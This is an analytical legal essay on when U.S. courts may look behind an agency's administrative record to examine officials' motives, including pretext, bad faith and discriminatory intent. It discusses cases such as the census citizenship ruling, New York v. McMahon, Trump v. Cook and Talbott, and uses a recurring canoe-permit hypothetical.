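This argument fits boards and commissions, as well as the vitamin rules, which more than one commissioner had handled. It does not fit a decision made by one person, as the Supreme Court conceded in *Fayerweather*, where only one judge had tried the case. It also does not answer a charge like the railroads', that the same fear had swayed a whole board. Holmes rejected that charge because the trial judge had found no support for it.

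Even a single official may be a poor witness to his own past thinking. In *Fayerweather* the Court would admit only "open and tangible facts", on which both sides could bring evidence. Only the judge could say what he had been thinking, so nobody could contradict him. Holmes added that people often reach sound judgments from experience they cannot put into words. Some of the Nebraska board's members could not explain their figures very well, but he thought they had a right to use their judgment if they were honest. Cross-examination may therefore embarrass an honest official who has a bad memory and fail to expose a dishonest one who has rehearsed. Secretary Wallace's testimony left his trial judges divided.

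This is probably the best argument for keeping officials off the witness stand, but it does not justify excluding other evidence of their thinking. Judges often hear testimony about intent. The Love Canal master counted "literally dozens" of settings in which they examine officials' thinking, and gave the example of a teacher who claimed that a school board had dropped him for exercising his right to free speech. An email that an official wrote on the morning of the decision does not depend on anyone's memory. If later testimony about motive is unreliable, courts have more reason to want drafts and messages from the time, which agencies generally leave out of the administrative record.

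### Whether motive matters at all

The arguments so far concern the burden and quality of evidence about motive, but the D.C. Circuit has also said that motive is legally irrelevant in ordinary cases. In a dispute over a subpoena to the Comptroller of the Currency, the court had ruled that the government cannot use the deliberative process privilege in a lawsuit directed at its own intent. The government worried that challengers would now demand drafts in ordinary cases by claiming that an illegal motive had made a decision arbitrary. Judge Silberman (1998) replied in *In re Subpoena Duces Tecum* that courts judge an ordinary decision by the agency's stated reasons. He wrote that the officials' "actual subjective motivation" is legally "immaterial", with an exception for cases in which the challenger can show that they acted in bad faith or otherwise improperly. He added that where no record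 exists, a challenger may ask how the agency reached its decision in order to create one, but is not necessarily entitled to ask about motives.

On this view, the law governs what agencies do, not how their officials feel. If the river is full, the land agency should refuse the outfitter's permit, even if the officer enjoys refusing it. Setting the refusal aside would achieve nothing, because a kinder officer would also have to refuse the permit.

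That is persuasive when the law and the evidence allow only one answer, but they often allow several. If two surveys disagree about the river, the officer may lawfully grant or refuse the outfitter's permit, and he might refuse it because of his brother-in-law's business rather than anything to do with the river. Silberman's exception is also hard to explain if motive is immaterial, since proof of bad faith would then be immaterial too. A defender could answer that bad faith matters because it removes the court's reason for trusting the stated grounds. This seems partly right, but it concedes that courts care whether the stated reason was the real one and usually trust that it was.

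### An agency that compiles its own record

The main objection to relying on the record is that the agency prepares the evidence against itself and writes its reasons knowing that a judge may read them. An official who has decided for a bad reason can ask the staff for a memo that supports a good one. *Franklin Savings* makes this harder to catch, because the questions Wall did not have to answer included what information he had relied on. The savings association complained that the agency's file might be incomplete, and Wall was an obvious person to ask.

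Defenders reply that a contrived reason is often a bad one. An official who chose a result for one purpose may not have gathered the evidence needed to justify it on another ground, and a judge who reads the record closely can notice what is missing.

The vitamin disputes give this reply some support. Schmidt never had to testify about his 13 days, but later in 1974 the same court sent the rules back to the FDA for a fault in the hearing. Friendly explained in his second opinion in *National Nutritional Foods* that the hearing examiner had stopped a leading opponent from cross-examining the scientist who had chaired the committee behind the recommended daily allowances, the figures the rules depended on.

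Anderson (1977), in *National Nutritional Foods Association v. Mathews*, reviewed a separate pair of FDA rules that restricted doses above 10,000 international units of vitamin A and 400 of vitamin D to prescription sale. The challengers again asked for Schmidt's testimony, and the courts again refused and accepted a sworn written statement instead. The FDA mainly argued that these products were drugs because people used them to treat or prevent disease, but under the statute, whether a product was a drug depended above all on the sellers' intent. Schmidt stated that his main concern had been the harm high doses could do. But toxicity was not part of the legal definition of a drug, and the record contained no evidence that the sellers promoted the pills as treatments. The court struck down both rules as arbitrary.

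That case shows how a decision made out of one concern can fail a legal test about something else. No one found bad faith, and Schmidt was open about his worry, so the court was not exposing a lie. The court also had more than the original file, since it could read Schmidt's own account of what had influenced him.

The defenders' reply fails when the false reason is also a good one. The land agency's file might contain a sound survey that supports refusing the permit, even if the officer opened the survey only after his brother-in-law called. A capable staff can usually find respectable support for either side of a close question, and some choices, such as which of two qualified applicants should get the last permit, need very little. Close reading of the record will not expose the pretext in such cases, as the Supreme Court found in 2019 in the case about adding a citizenship question to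 the census. The defenders then have to argue that hidden motives are too rare, or questioning officials too burdensome, to justify looking for them. No one can easily tell how rare such motives are, because a well-supported pretext and an honest reason can leave the same documents in the file.

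## The case for looking behind the record when bad faith is shown

A challenger who suspects that an agency's well-supported reasons are a pretext needs evidence from outside the file the agency supplied, and courts sometimes help the challenger get it. Lawyers ask for this help in three ways that are easy to confuse, and a judge who readily grants one may refuse another.

### Completing the record, supplementing it and asking why

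Suppose the officer who refused the canoe permit had read a new boat count before he decided, but the agency left it out of the file it gave the court. The outfitter could ask the judge to order the agency to complete the record by adding the count. Under the record rule, a court reviews a decision on the administrative record and not on new evidence. Adding the count needs no exception to that rule, because the count belonged in the record from the start.

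The outfitter might also want the judge to read a paper the officer never saw, in which an engineer explains how landing canoes wear away a riverbank. Adding it would supplement the record. Courts occasionally allow this when they need background to follow a technical decision, or when the agency explained itself too poorly for anyone to review what it did.

Finally, the outfitter might want to question the officer under oath about his brother-in-law. That would be extra-record discovery into the officer's reasons, which the mental-processes bar forbids unless the outfitter makes the strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior that *Overton Park* requires.

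Kranz explains that courts ordinarily trust an agency about the process it followed, the record it relied on and the reasons it had. A request to complete the record disputes only what the agency relied on, and a record can be incomplete without anyone having lied, for example because a clerk lost a boat count. A request to question the officer about his motives is more serious because it usually implies that the letter of refusal was dishonest.

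Courts also disagree about how much a challenger must show. Joun (2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts, reviewed the tests in *New York v. McMahon*. The First Circuit, which hears appeals from his court, has never said what a challenger must show to have a record completed. Trial judges in his district generally require "clear evidence" that something is missing, but they also describe the test as reasonable, non-speculative grounds, which sounds much easier to meet. The challenger must also identify the missing documents fairly precisely. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York refused discovery to a betting company suing the Small Business Administration because nobody had shown that the agency considered any document it left out of the record.

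Judges agree that discovery into an agency's reasons requires a strong showing of bad faith, but they differ over what meets that standard. In a 2025 case against the National Institutes of Health, a Massachusetts judge held that pretext can itself be evidence of bad faith. Another Massachusetts judge, in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* (2025), ordered discovery beyond the record because the record was too thin for him to analyze what the agency had done. His reason resembles the one in *Overton Park*, the Memphis highway case, where the challengers did not need to show bad faith because the Secretary had made no findings.

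The labels also vary. Gavoor and Platt (2020), in *Administrative Records After Department of Commerce v. New York*, treat the bad-faith exception as one kind of supplementing the record, and they think courts should generally do no more than complete it. Joun treats discovery into reasons as a separate request with its own test.

### The citizenship question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. His department's Census Bureau had advised against the question because it expected fewer households to respond. Ross said the Justice Department had asked for the question because it wanted better citizenship data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 law against racial discrimination in voting. States, cities and advocacy groups sued him in New York.

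The administrative record that the government filed in June 2018 included the Justice Department's letter. A judge who read only that file would have seen one department ask another for help and get it. But Ross then added a short memo disclosing that he had been considering the question since soon after he took office in early 2017. He also disclosed that he and his staff had asked whether the Justice Department would request the question, so he had apparently solicited the request he claimed to be granting.

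The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete. In July the trial judge ordered the government to complete it and, at the same time, allowed extra-record discovery, including depositions of officials. The government then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. According to Gavoor and Platt, emails in those pages confirmed that Ross and his staff had started exploring the citizenship question shortly after his confirmation, tried to get other agencies to ask for citizenship data, and eventually persuaded the Justice Department to request it on voting-rights grounds. The judge also ordered Ross himself to testify, but the Supreme Court blocked the deposition and it never took place.

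The Supreme Court decided *Department of Commerce v. New York* in June 2019. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for two majorities. He and the four other conservative justices held that the evidence supported Ross's choice, since a Secretary may reasonably prefer a direct question even at the risk of a lower response rate. He and the four liberal justices also held that the choice could not stand, because the reason Ross gave for it was not the real one.

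Roberts first held that the trial judge had ordered the discovery too early, because in July 2018 only completing the record was justified. But the 12,000 pages then showed that voting rights had played an insignificant part in the decision, which largely justified the discovery after the fact. The Court therefore considered all the evidence.

In ruling on pretext, Roberts accepted that a new Secretary may arrive with policies in mind, look for allies in other departments and have lawyers find a legal basis for what he wants. A court may not reject his decision just because he also had unstated reasons or was influenced by politics. Roberts found no single step improper. But the voting-rights reason was the only one Ross had given, and it seemed to have had almost nothing to do with his decision. Roberts called it contrived and returned the matter to the department for a genuine explanation.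 The government dropped the question two weeks later. The Congressional Research Service (2019) said this probably left nothing to decide in the remaining lawsuits.

The case is good evidence that reading the record closely is not enough, since five justices examined Ross's reasoning on its merits and found it sound. It is weaker evidence for putting officials under oath, because Ross never testified and much of the proof of bad faith came from emails that the government should have filed at the beginning.

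### Thomas's dissent and the criticism from scholars

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, thought it unprecedented for the Court to set aside a decision only because it doubted the decision-maker's sincerity. The Court had just agreed that the evidence supported Ross's decision, and it had never before found *Overton Park*'s exception satisfied. Thomas accused the majority of paying only "lipservice" to the presumption of regularity.

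Thomas also thought the evidence was consistent with an innocent explanation. A Secretary who favored a policy could have looked for a legal basis for it, asked the department that enforces voting law whether better data would help, and been told that it would. He may well have had other reasons too, but that would not make the stated reason false. Thomas wrote that a judge who already distrusted the Secretary could pin these facts to a corkboard, connect them with string and see a conspiracy.

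He worried most about the next case. Opponents of a major policy nearly always accuse the officials behind it of hidden motives. If evidence like this were enough, they would have every reason to demand discovery, and lawsuits over agency decisions would turn into endless searches of officials' files. He hoped lawyers would come to regard the ruling as "a ticket good for this day and this train only".

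Thomas is right that the order of events proves little by itself, and Roberts largely agreed. The fact hardest to reconcile with an innocent explanation is that the Justice Department, after asking for better data, declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of supplying it. Officials who needed the data would presumably have wanted to know which method produced the best data.

Thomas relied partly on earlier work by Gavoor and Platt, who argue that the Administrative Procedure Act contains no bad-faith exception. They regard Marshall's sentence in *Overton Park* as a passing remark on a point the parties had not argued and the Court did not need to decide. They suggest that he may have meant it as a stopgap until agencies learned to keep proper records. In their view, the census ruling revived the remark without explaining it, because Roberts never specified which of the 12,000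 pages amounted to a strong showing. But they approve of his holding that the discovery came too early, and they don't object when the parties agree to add documents.

Their complaint about vagueness seems fair, and lower courts have since had to work out what the ruling requires. The argument from the statute's text is less convincing. The Act requires courts to review "the whole record", but it contains neither the presumption of regularity nor the bar on questioning officials, both of which judges created. If judges should drop the exception because Congress did not write it, they would need some other ground for keeping the bar.

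### Needing evidence of bad faith to look for it

The outfitter must make a strong showing that the officer acted in bad faith before anyone may question him. But most of the proof, if there is any, is in the officer's messages and memory, which the outfitter cannot reach without discovery. Challengers must therefore show bad faith before they can get most of the evidence for it.

Without Ross's extra memo, the challengers in the census case would have had a much weaker argument that the record was incomplete, and the emails might have stayed in the department's files. Other challengers rely on a former employee who will talk, a decision that came before the study meant to support it, or something an official blurted out in public. Ascher (2026), in *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*, notes that officials used to have the sense to keep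 improper motives out of public view. The exception is thus most likely to catch careless officials and unlikely to catch those who hide their motives well.

A defender of the rule could reply that the law often works this way. The police need some evidence of a crime before they can search a house for more, and few people find that absurd, because that evidence can be much weaker than what the police hope to find. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how strong the first showing should be, and a strong showing of bad faith seems uncomfortably close to what the challenger would have to prove at the end.

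Boyer has proposed letting signs of pretext meet the threshold. The outfitter might then need to show only that the agency drafted the refusal before the survey arrived, or that it cited crowding on the river in the same week that it licensed the brother-in-law for a dozen more trips. The outfitter would not have to prove that the officer was corrupt.

Thomas's objection has some force here, because many honest decisions look odd to the people who lost. The census ruling contains a partial answer. Roberts objected to Ross stating a reason that played no part in his decision, not to his having an unstated one, so a sign of pretext should count only if it suggests that the agency would have decided the same way without the reason it gave. Roberts's view of the timing also suggests that a judge who sees some signs of pretext could first make the agency complete its record, then allow written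 questions, and allow depositions only if the answers made them necessary. The challenger would then need a little more evidence at each step, which is easier than producing it all at the start.

### Half a department's jobs

*New York v. McMahon* shows how a trial court now applies these ideas. On March 11, 2025, the Department of Education announced that it would lay off about half its staff. A group of states, school districts, nonprofits and unions sued, arguing that the department was dismantling itself, which only Congress could authorize. Judge Joun blocked the layoffs in May, but the Supreme Court suspended his order in July. He withdrew it in October after the appeals court sent the case back to him, but the lawsuit continued.

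The administrative record the government filed in August contained organization charts, retirement forms, emailed instructions for people losing their jobs, spreadsheets of the affected positions, and a memo asking the government's personnel office to waive a waiting period. The challengers asked for all three kinds of help. The government replied that the record was complete, that nobody had shown bad faith, that the requests were far too broad, and that the law protected its internal deliberations.

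The record contained several lists of posts to cut, and they did not match one another or the layoffs that followed. One document listed no planned cuts at the office for English language learners, which then lost 12 employees. Joun refused to order the agency to produce papers explaining the changes, because no one had shown that such papers existed. He did order it to produce a final list of the eliminated posts, because he reasonably concluded that an agency dismissing half its staff would keep one.

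He also ordered the department to add two sets of documents that the challengers could identify. A former manager had sworn that directors in the student aid office were told in February to list which of their functions the law required. The White House budget office and the personnel office had issued a joint memo requiring every agency to submit a reorganization plan by March 13.

The government argued that the deliberative process privilege covered both. Joun answered that the privilege protects only advice given before a decision, and that the department had written these documents after deciding on layoffs. If so, it is hard to see why they belonged in the record of that decision. He may have been thinking of two decisions, one to make large cuts and a later one about which posts to cut, but he did not separate them clearly. He also had a better fallback argument, that the privilege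 often gives way when the documents may shed light on government misconduct.

The request to supplement the record was easier. The only reasoning in the file was three bullet points about efficiency, legal compliance and cost. Joun called them "a vague word salad" and asked how removing half a department would make it more efficient. He ordered the government to produce whatever else would help him understand the decision.

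Joun then allowed discovery into the department's reasons, including depositions. In the file, the department cited efficiency, but the President had told reporters days before the announcement that he wanted to close the department. After the announcement, the Secretary of Education, Linda McMahon, confirmed that the layoffs were a first step toward closing it. Joun held that this mismatch, together with the suspicious timing, was enough "prima facie evidence of pretext to warrant a finding of bad faith". His approach is close to the one Boyer favors. He limited the questions to how the department had decided on the layoffs and refused discovery into the harm the challengers had suffered.

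The census ruling is a problem for this part of his order, because Roberts held that a judge should complete the record before allowing discovery into motive, and Joun ordered both at once. Joun said the census case was different because the government there had admitted its first filing was incomplete, whereas the Education Department insisted it had filed everything. That would have been a good reason not to wait if nothing had been missing, but Joun had just identified several missing documents. Waiting a few weeks for them would have made his order safer on appeal.

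The depositions were probably meant to show how the department chose the posts and whether anyone seriously considered efficiency. The President and the Secretary had announced their aim in public, but those statements don't show either. In September 2026 Ascher was still presenting the order as an example of how challengers can now look behind an agency's stated reasons.

### How many judges have stopped trusting the government

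Joun is one of many judges who have become more suspicious since January 2025. The fullest count comes from Goodman, Watt and colleagues (2026), in *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)*. By November 2025 they had found:

- 26 cases in which judges raised concerns that the government had not complied with court orders
- more than 60 in which judges distrusted information the government gave them
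- 68 in which judges found an agency's action arbitrary and capricious

The numbers have since risen. Ascher puts the cases of distrust at 90 by March 2026. Goodman put noncompliance at 34 in the Conversations with Bill Kristol interview *The Trump Administration, the Supreme Court, and the Rule of Law*.

The study includes only conduct that came directly to a court's attention, and it leaves out some criticism of prosecutors that does not fit the three groups. It collects cases in which something went wrong and does not count those in which judges accepted the government's word without comment, so it cannot show how often distrust occurs. The groups also measure different things, since an agency can be arbitrary but honest, as the FDA was about vitamins. A ruling remains on the list even if a higher court later blocks its effect, as happened to Joun's first order against the layoffs.

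The suspicion crosses party lines to some extent. Judges appointed by Republican presidents made 21 of the 68 findings of arbitrary action, although a single judge, Royce Lamberth, made six of those. ProPublica searched hundreds of cases more narrowly, for criticism of Justice Department lawyers that mentioned the presumption of regularity by name, and had found more than 40 examples by July 2026. About half came from a few districts, including Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where many challenges to the administration end up and where Democratic appointees often hear them. But a Trump-appointed judge in Rhode Island wrote that the presumption "no longer holds" for the Justice Department, after its lawyers withheld information from her while seeking children's medical records.

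Some of the mistakes that provoked judges were simply careless. In one immigration case, the government's papers listed a 2009 marijuana conviction for a detainee who would have been four years old at the time. In a New Jersey case, Judge Christine O'Hearn said she would no longer accept the government's statements of fact unless someone with personal knowledge swore to them. This remedy is modest because it does not inquire into officials' motives and requires only the kind of proof that other litigants have to provide.

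The Justice Department told ProPublica that it stands behind the integrity and good faith of its lawyers. It also pointed out that Zia Faruqui, a magistrate judge in Washington and one of its harshest critics, had been wrong on the law in a grand jury dispute, and that the chief judge had overruled him.

Many people who dislike the government's recent conduct still want the presumption of regularity to survive. Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the Justice Department, argued for protecting it in Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for 'deference doctrine'* (2025). Legal Theory Blog's *Miller on the Presumption of Regularity During Regime Change* (2026) presents a forthcoming article by the law professor Darrell Miller, who is particularly concerned that the President has removed the barriers that separated the White House from the Justice Department since Watergate.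 If those barriers helped make officials' statements reliable, judges have less reason to assume regularity without them. A later administration that restored them could reasonably expect judges to believe it again.

### A governor of the Federal Reserve

The Supreme Court returned to pretext in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), this time with the President as the decision-maker. Lisa Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause", which the statute does not define. On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, the head of a federal housing agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. Less than half an hour later, President Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" He sent her a dismissal letter within the week.

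The accusation was that Cook took out a $203,000 mortgage on a house in Michigan in June 2021 and promised to make it her main home for a year, then made the same promise fourteen days later when she took out a $540,000 mortgage on a property in Georgia. Lenders often charge less for a mortgage on a main home. Cook sued, and a trial judge ordered that she keep her post while the case went on.

At the Supreme Court, the government argued that judges could not review the President's view of what counts as cause, or that, if they could, almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness would qualify. Solicitor General John Sauer relied on the presumption of regularity and told the justices that the Court had consistently declined to probe presidents' subjective motivations. Justice Kavanaugh was unconvinced. In exchanges that Just Security reproduces, he worried that a president who could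 not dismiss a governor over policy would have people search her past for something to use against her.

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled for Cook, five to four. Roberts wrote that cause must be substantial, and that the main question was whether the reason given truly implied unfitness for the job or was just a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. He repeated the census ruling's line that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He warned that without such limits, any past misstep could serve as "a ready pretext" for removing a governor.

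The Court instead ruled for Cook on the narrow ground that she had received no proper notice of the charges and no chance to answer them. She was entitled to some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, and a social media post provided none of these. The Court did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether the mortgages would be sufficient cause, and it left the President free to try again. It had ruled similarly for the stockyard firms in 1938.

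Just Security describes two readings of the passage on pretext. Under the first, judges may now examine a president's motives for removing a governor. Under the second, they may only require a serious cause connected to the job and check carefully that it exists. Just Security prefers the first. The second fits the decision better, because the limits Roberts describes concern how serious the misconduct is and how it relates to the governor's duties, and a judge can assess both without knowing what the President thought. But the second reading makes the quotation from the census case hard to explain, since that case was about an official's real reason.

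Thomas dissented again, citing a 1926 decision under which courts must presume that an official's stated reasons are valid and that the facts behind them are true. He wrote that Cook had promised to live mainly in two places at once, and that a bank would have had grounds to dismiss a loan officer for that. His argument is powerful because the stated reason might be both a pretext and a good reason. If Cook did commit fraud, many people would want her removed whatever the President's motive was. The majority answered that nobody had yet established the facts, and that Cook should have a chance to dispute them first.

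In The New Digest's *Cooking Up A Mess*, the law professor Adrian Vermeule attacked the Court's passage on pretext. He pointed out that the census ruling interpreted the arbitrary-and-capricious standard in the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not bind the President. The Court also did not say whether a challenger seeking a president's internal communications must make the usual strong showing or meet a higher standard. In his view, even ordinary agencies should only have to offer an adequate public justification, whether or not it is sincere.

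He also warned that if judges dismiss a president's decisions as pretextual, the president might start dismissing their rulings on the same ground. He argued that the presumption of regularity therefore works as a kind of peace treaty, drawing on the comparison between officials and judges in the 1941 *Morgan* opinion. The danger may be real, and it gives judges a reason to be cautious, but it is not evidence that a particular explanation is true. The comparison is also uneven, because a judge's ruling can be appealed, while a president who removes an official answers to nobody within the executive branch.

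*Cook* has not settled how much the Supreme Court trusts the present government. Ascher observes that the Court has not explicitly addressed the presumption of regularity since January 2025, and that it has consistently granted the administration's requests for interim relief from lower-court orders, despite claims that officials were acting irregularly. If the President gives Cook a hearing and dismisses her again, the trial judge will have to decide, without a test from the *Cook* opinion, whether her lawyers may see what the President and Pulte wrote to each other.

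## When motive is itself the legal question

Unlike the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, some laws forbid particular motives, and a judge cannot apply those laws without deciding why an official acted.

### Discrimination, retaliation and hostility

Suppose the officer refused the canoe permit because the outfitter is Black. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids that, but a judge who knows only that the river is crowded cannot tell whether it happened. Figures showing that the agency refuses Black applicants more often would not normally be enough either, because the Supreme Court requires proof of intent as well as unequal results.

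Or suppose the outfitter had criticized the agency in the local newspaper, and the officer refused the permit in retaliation. An agency can refuse a permit for many ordinary reasons, but the First Amendment prohibits it from refusing one to punish speech.

Hostility to a group, which judges call animus, can also make a decision unlawful. For most policies that treat groups differently, courts require only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. In 1973, however, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that denied food stamps to households of unrelated people. Congress had apparently written the rule to target hippies, and the Court held that a "desire to harm a politically unpopular group" is not a legitimate aim.

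A claim that an agency reasoned poorly differs from a claim that it discriminated, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled on both after the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a program that shielded from deportation many people who had come to the country as children. As Hurst explains in *The Scope of Evidentiary Review in Constitutional Challenges to Agency Action* (2021), the challengers won on reasoning because the Secretary had not considered how far people had come to rely on the program. The justices could reach that conclusion without asking what the Secretary thought of immigrants. The discrimination claim failed because the challengers had not raised "a plausible inference" that discrimination was a motivating factor.

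### A zoning dispute in Arlington Heights

In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court explained how to prove a forbidden motive. A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 townhouses for people with low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb. The 1970 census had counted 27 Black residents there out of about 64,000. The village had zoned the land for single-family houses and refused to rezone it, so the developer sued for racial discrimination.

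Justice Powell wrote that a challenger does not have to prove that race was the only reason or even the main one, since officials rarely act for a single reason. It is enough that race was a motivating factor. Officials seldom admit to such a motive, so he listed the kinds of evidence from which a judge might infer it:

- the effect of the decision, and whether it falls more heavily on one race
- the historical background, especially earlier official acts with a discriminatory purpose
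- the events leading up to the decision
- departures from the usual procedure
- departures from the usual standards, as when the factors that officials normally care about pointed the other way
- what the decision-makers said at the time, including in minutes and reports

As an example of a suspicious sequence of events, Powell wrote that the case would have looked very different if the village had always allowed apartments on the land and then changed the zoning when it heard about the townhouses.

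Powell was much more cautious about testimony. Members of a public body might have to testify about their purpose "in some extraordinary instances", and even then a privilege would often protect them. He cited *Overton Park* for the view that courts should usually avoid such questioning. So even when motive decides the case, a judge should look first at documents and patterns of conduct. This partly answers the worry that officials make poor witnesses to their own thinking, because most of the evidence on Powell's list does not depend on anyone's memory.

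Even if a challenger proves that race played a part in a decision, the government can still save the decision by proving that it would have done the same thing without the improper motive. The justices applied the same rule that day to a teacher who had lost his job partly for calling a radio station about his school's dress code. The reasoning is that someone the government would have turned down anyway has lost nothing through its prejudice. That may be hard to accept for a person who has just proved the prejudice, but the rule does put the burden of proof on the government.

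The developer lost its constitutional claim. The village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959, had followed its usual procedure, and had a long-standing policy on where apartments could go.

The *Arlington Heights* test is stricter than the one Chief Justice Roberts applied to the citizenship question, under which officials could have unstated political reasons. Under *Arlington Heights*, a genuine reason is not enough if a forbidden one also influenced the decision, unless the government shows that it would have made the same decision for the genuine reason alone.

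### The canoe permit again

Suppose the land agency decided 30 permit applications over five years. It granted 18 of the 24 from white outfitters and one of the six from Black outfitters. The gap is large, but six applications are too few to prove much, so the judge looks at the rest of the evidence.

Three years ago, the same office settled a complaint that it had refused to hire Black river guides. The officer normally visits the landing site before he decides, but this time he did not. The survey put the river at 60 percent of capacity, and he had always granted permits at that level. On the day he met the outfitter, he emailed a colleague that the regulars would not want "that crowd" on the water.

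He might have meant any large group of beginners. A judge could still conclude from the evidence as a whole that race was a motivating factor. The agency would then have to show that it would have refused the permit anyway. It might offer evidence that a flood damaged the banks in March and that it had refused every application since, including four from white outfitters. If the judge believes that, the refusal stands. If the officer instead made an exception for one of the four, the agency will probably lose.

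The outfitter can make this case without putting the officer under oath. But the other 29 applications, the old complaint and the email are unlikely to be in the 212 pages the agency certified as its record.

### Whether the record rule applies

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "contrary to constitutional right", and the same section contains the whole-record requirement. An agency can therefore argue that the outfitter's discrimination claim must rest on the certified file, like any other claim under the Act. The outfitter can reply that courts have long let people sue the government directly under the Constitution, and that the Act's limits on evidence do not apply to those suits.

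The Supreme Court has never settled the question. In 1988 it let a former CIA employee, dismissed after he disclosed that he was gay, pursue constitutional claims. It expected the trial judge to control discovery to protect the agency's secrets, which suggests the justices thought some discovery was possible. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought any such claim was subject to the Act's provisions on judicial review unless Congress had specifically excluded it.

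Hurst sorts the lower courts into three groups: those that apply the record rule to constitutional claims, those that decide claim by claim, and those that do not apply it at all. Currey, in *Rationalizing the Administrative Record for Equitable Constitutional Claims* (2024), collects examples. An appeals court held in 2017 that a Navy chaplain's constitutional claim had to be decided on the administrative record unless he showed bad faith. An Alabama court had earlier recognized a separate constitutional claim only if it rested on different facts from the claim under the Act. In a Chicago case about immigration rules, which Currey uses as a model, challengers said the rules' neutral language concealed a plan to admit fewer nonwhite immigrants, and the judge allowed discovery.

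Hurst would apply the record rule to every constitutional challenge to agency action, because the Act does not treat these challenges differently. Hurst also fears that without the rule, interest groups could obstruct routine regulation by demanding wide-ranging discovery. But Hurst would read the rule's bad-faith exception broadly.

Currey argues that the record rule comes from the ordinary principle that litigants can demand only relevant evidence, not from a statute. An official's motive is irrelevant to most claims under the Act, so challengers get no discovery about it. If the legal test for a claim includes intent, evidence of intent is relevant and the challenger should be able to seek it. This would not allow discovery in every constitutional case. For example, a challenger can prove that an official was never properly appointed without knowing why the official made a decision.

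Currey's proposal fits *Arlington Heights* better. Powell told judges to study history, procedure and past practice, which they could hardly do from a file assembled by the defendant. But the case does not settle the matter, because it concerned a village board and the Act does not apply to village boards. Hurst's worry about tactical claims is reasonable, but judges can dismiss a claim whose allegations do not plausibly suggest a forbidden motive, as the Supreme Court did in the DACA case. In practice, the outfitter would need only plausible allegations at the start under Currey's approach, while Hurst would still require a strong showing, even if a generous judge accepted less than usual.

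The question came up again in *Colorado v. HHS*, in which states are challenging the cancellation of about $11 billion in public health grants. On July 20, 2026, McElroy (2026), a federal judge in Rhode Island, ordered both sides to explain whether the states were entitled to discovery on their claims that the department violated the Constitution and exceeded its powers. She also asked whether the administrative record was complete and how any discovery should be limited. The last brief was due on August 24, and she suspended all other deadlines until she ruled. Currey's approach would probably give the states little discovery into motive, because a department's power to cancel a grant does not usually depend on why it wanted to.

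### Transgender troops

Motive matters much more in *Talbott v. United States*, a challenge to the exclusion of transgender people from the military. In January 2025 President Trump declared in an executive order that people "expressing a false 'gender identity'" could not meet the standards for military service. A month later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a policy that disqualified anyone with a history of gender dysphoria, a diagnosis for people distressed by a mismatch between their gender identity and their sex. The trial judge, Ana Reyes, blocked the policy in March, calling it "soaked in animus and dripping with pretext". Higher courts let the military enforce the policy while the government appealed.

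On June 1, 2026, a divided D.C. Circuit panel in *Talbott v. United States of America* restored protection for the plaintiffs who were already serving but not for those who wanted to enlist. Judge Wilkins, who wrote the lead opinion, relied on evidence much like Powell's. He compared Hegseth's policy with the one Defense Secretary James Mattis adopted in Trump's first term, which let troops who had already transitioned stay. Under the Mattis policy, recruits were screened for gender dysphoria in the previous three years, while Hegseth's covered their whole lives, including childhood, with no explanation.

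Hegseth's policy also denied waivers to anyone who had ever "attempted to transition". Reyes had asked whether that could include a woman who once wore slacks and a tie, but the government declined her invitation to clarify. The policy cited honesty, humility and integrity as reasons for the exclusion, but the government conceded that it had no evidence that people with gender dysphoria lack these qualities. Wilkins concluded that there was "direct evidence" of animus, in a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *D.C. Circuit* (2026).

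He reached that conclusion without testimony from Hegseth, because the officials had put their reasons in writing. But the ruling was only preliminary, and Wilkins acknowledged that the government might still win once both sides had developed the facts.

Judge Walker dissented. He would uphold a military policy if it reflects professional military judgment, addresses a military-wide need and does not conflict with a statute. On that view, Hegseth's feelings about transgender people hardly matter. Wilkins replied, in a passage quoted in Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, that judges should not ignore "invidious reasons that were expressly given" and imagine better ones. *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) gives Walker some support. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite the President's remarks about Muslims, because it could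 see an independent security reason for the restrictions.

Even Walker's test allows some questions about how the policy was made. Reyes had found no evidence that Trump or Hegseth consulted uniformed military leaders, according to Clearinghouse's *Talbott v. Trump*. If they did not, it is harder to call the policy a professional military judgment, though an appeals panel that considered the case in December 2025 had accepted it as one.

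### Ten questions for the Defense Secretary

Courts give department heads special protection from testifying. Thousands of lawsuits challenge their decisions, and a secretary who had to testify in even a small share of them would have little time for anything else. Subordinates often know more about the details. The concern in the 1941 *Morgan* decision about respect between the branches of government also applies, and it is greatest when the witness is a cabinet member.

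In 2022 the Ninth Circuit blocked a deposition of Betsy DeVos, a former Secretary of Education, in a lawsuit by student borrowers. It held that a challenger who wants a cabinet secretary's testimony must show that the agency acted in bad faith, that the information sought is essential to the case, and that there is no other way to get it. Written questions help a judge apply the last two requirements, because the answers may make a deposition unnecessary or show what information is still missing.

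Written questions also let a judge deal with privilege before anyone answers. In a lawsuit over a 2025 executive order on elections, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly's *Order on motion to compel discovery* (2025) allowed only questions about what the government had already done to carry out the executive order. She had the challengers redraft the questions to intrude less on internal deliberations. An order for live testimony can stall a case. In a dispute about deportations to El Salvador, the D.C. Circuit voted 2-1 to pause an order for testimony from government witnesses while it considered the government's objections, Notice & Comment reported.

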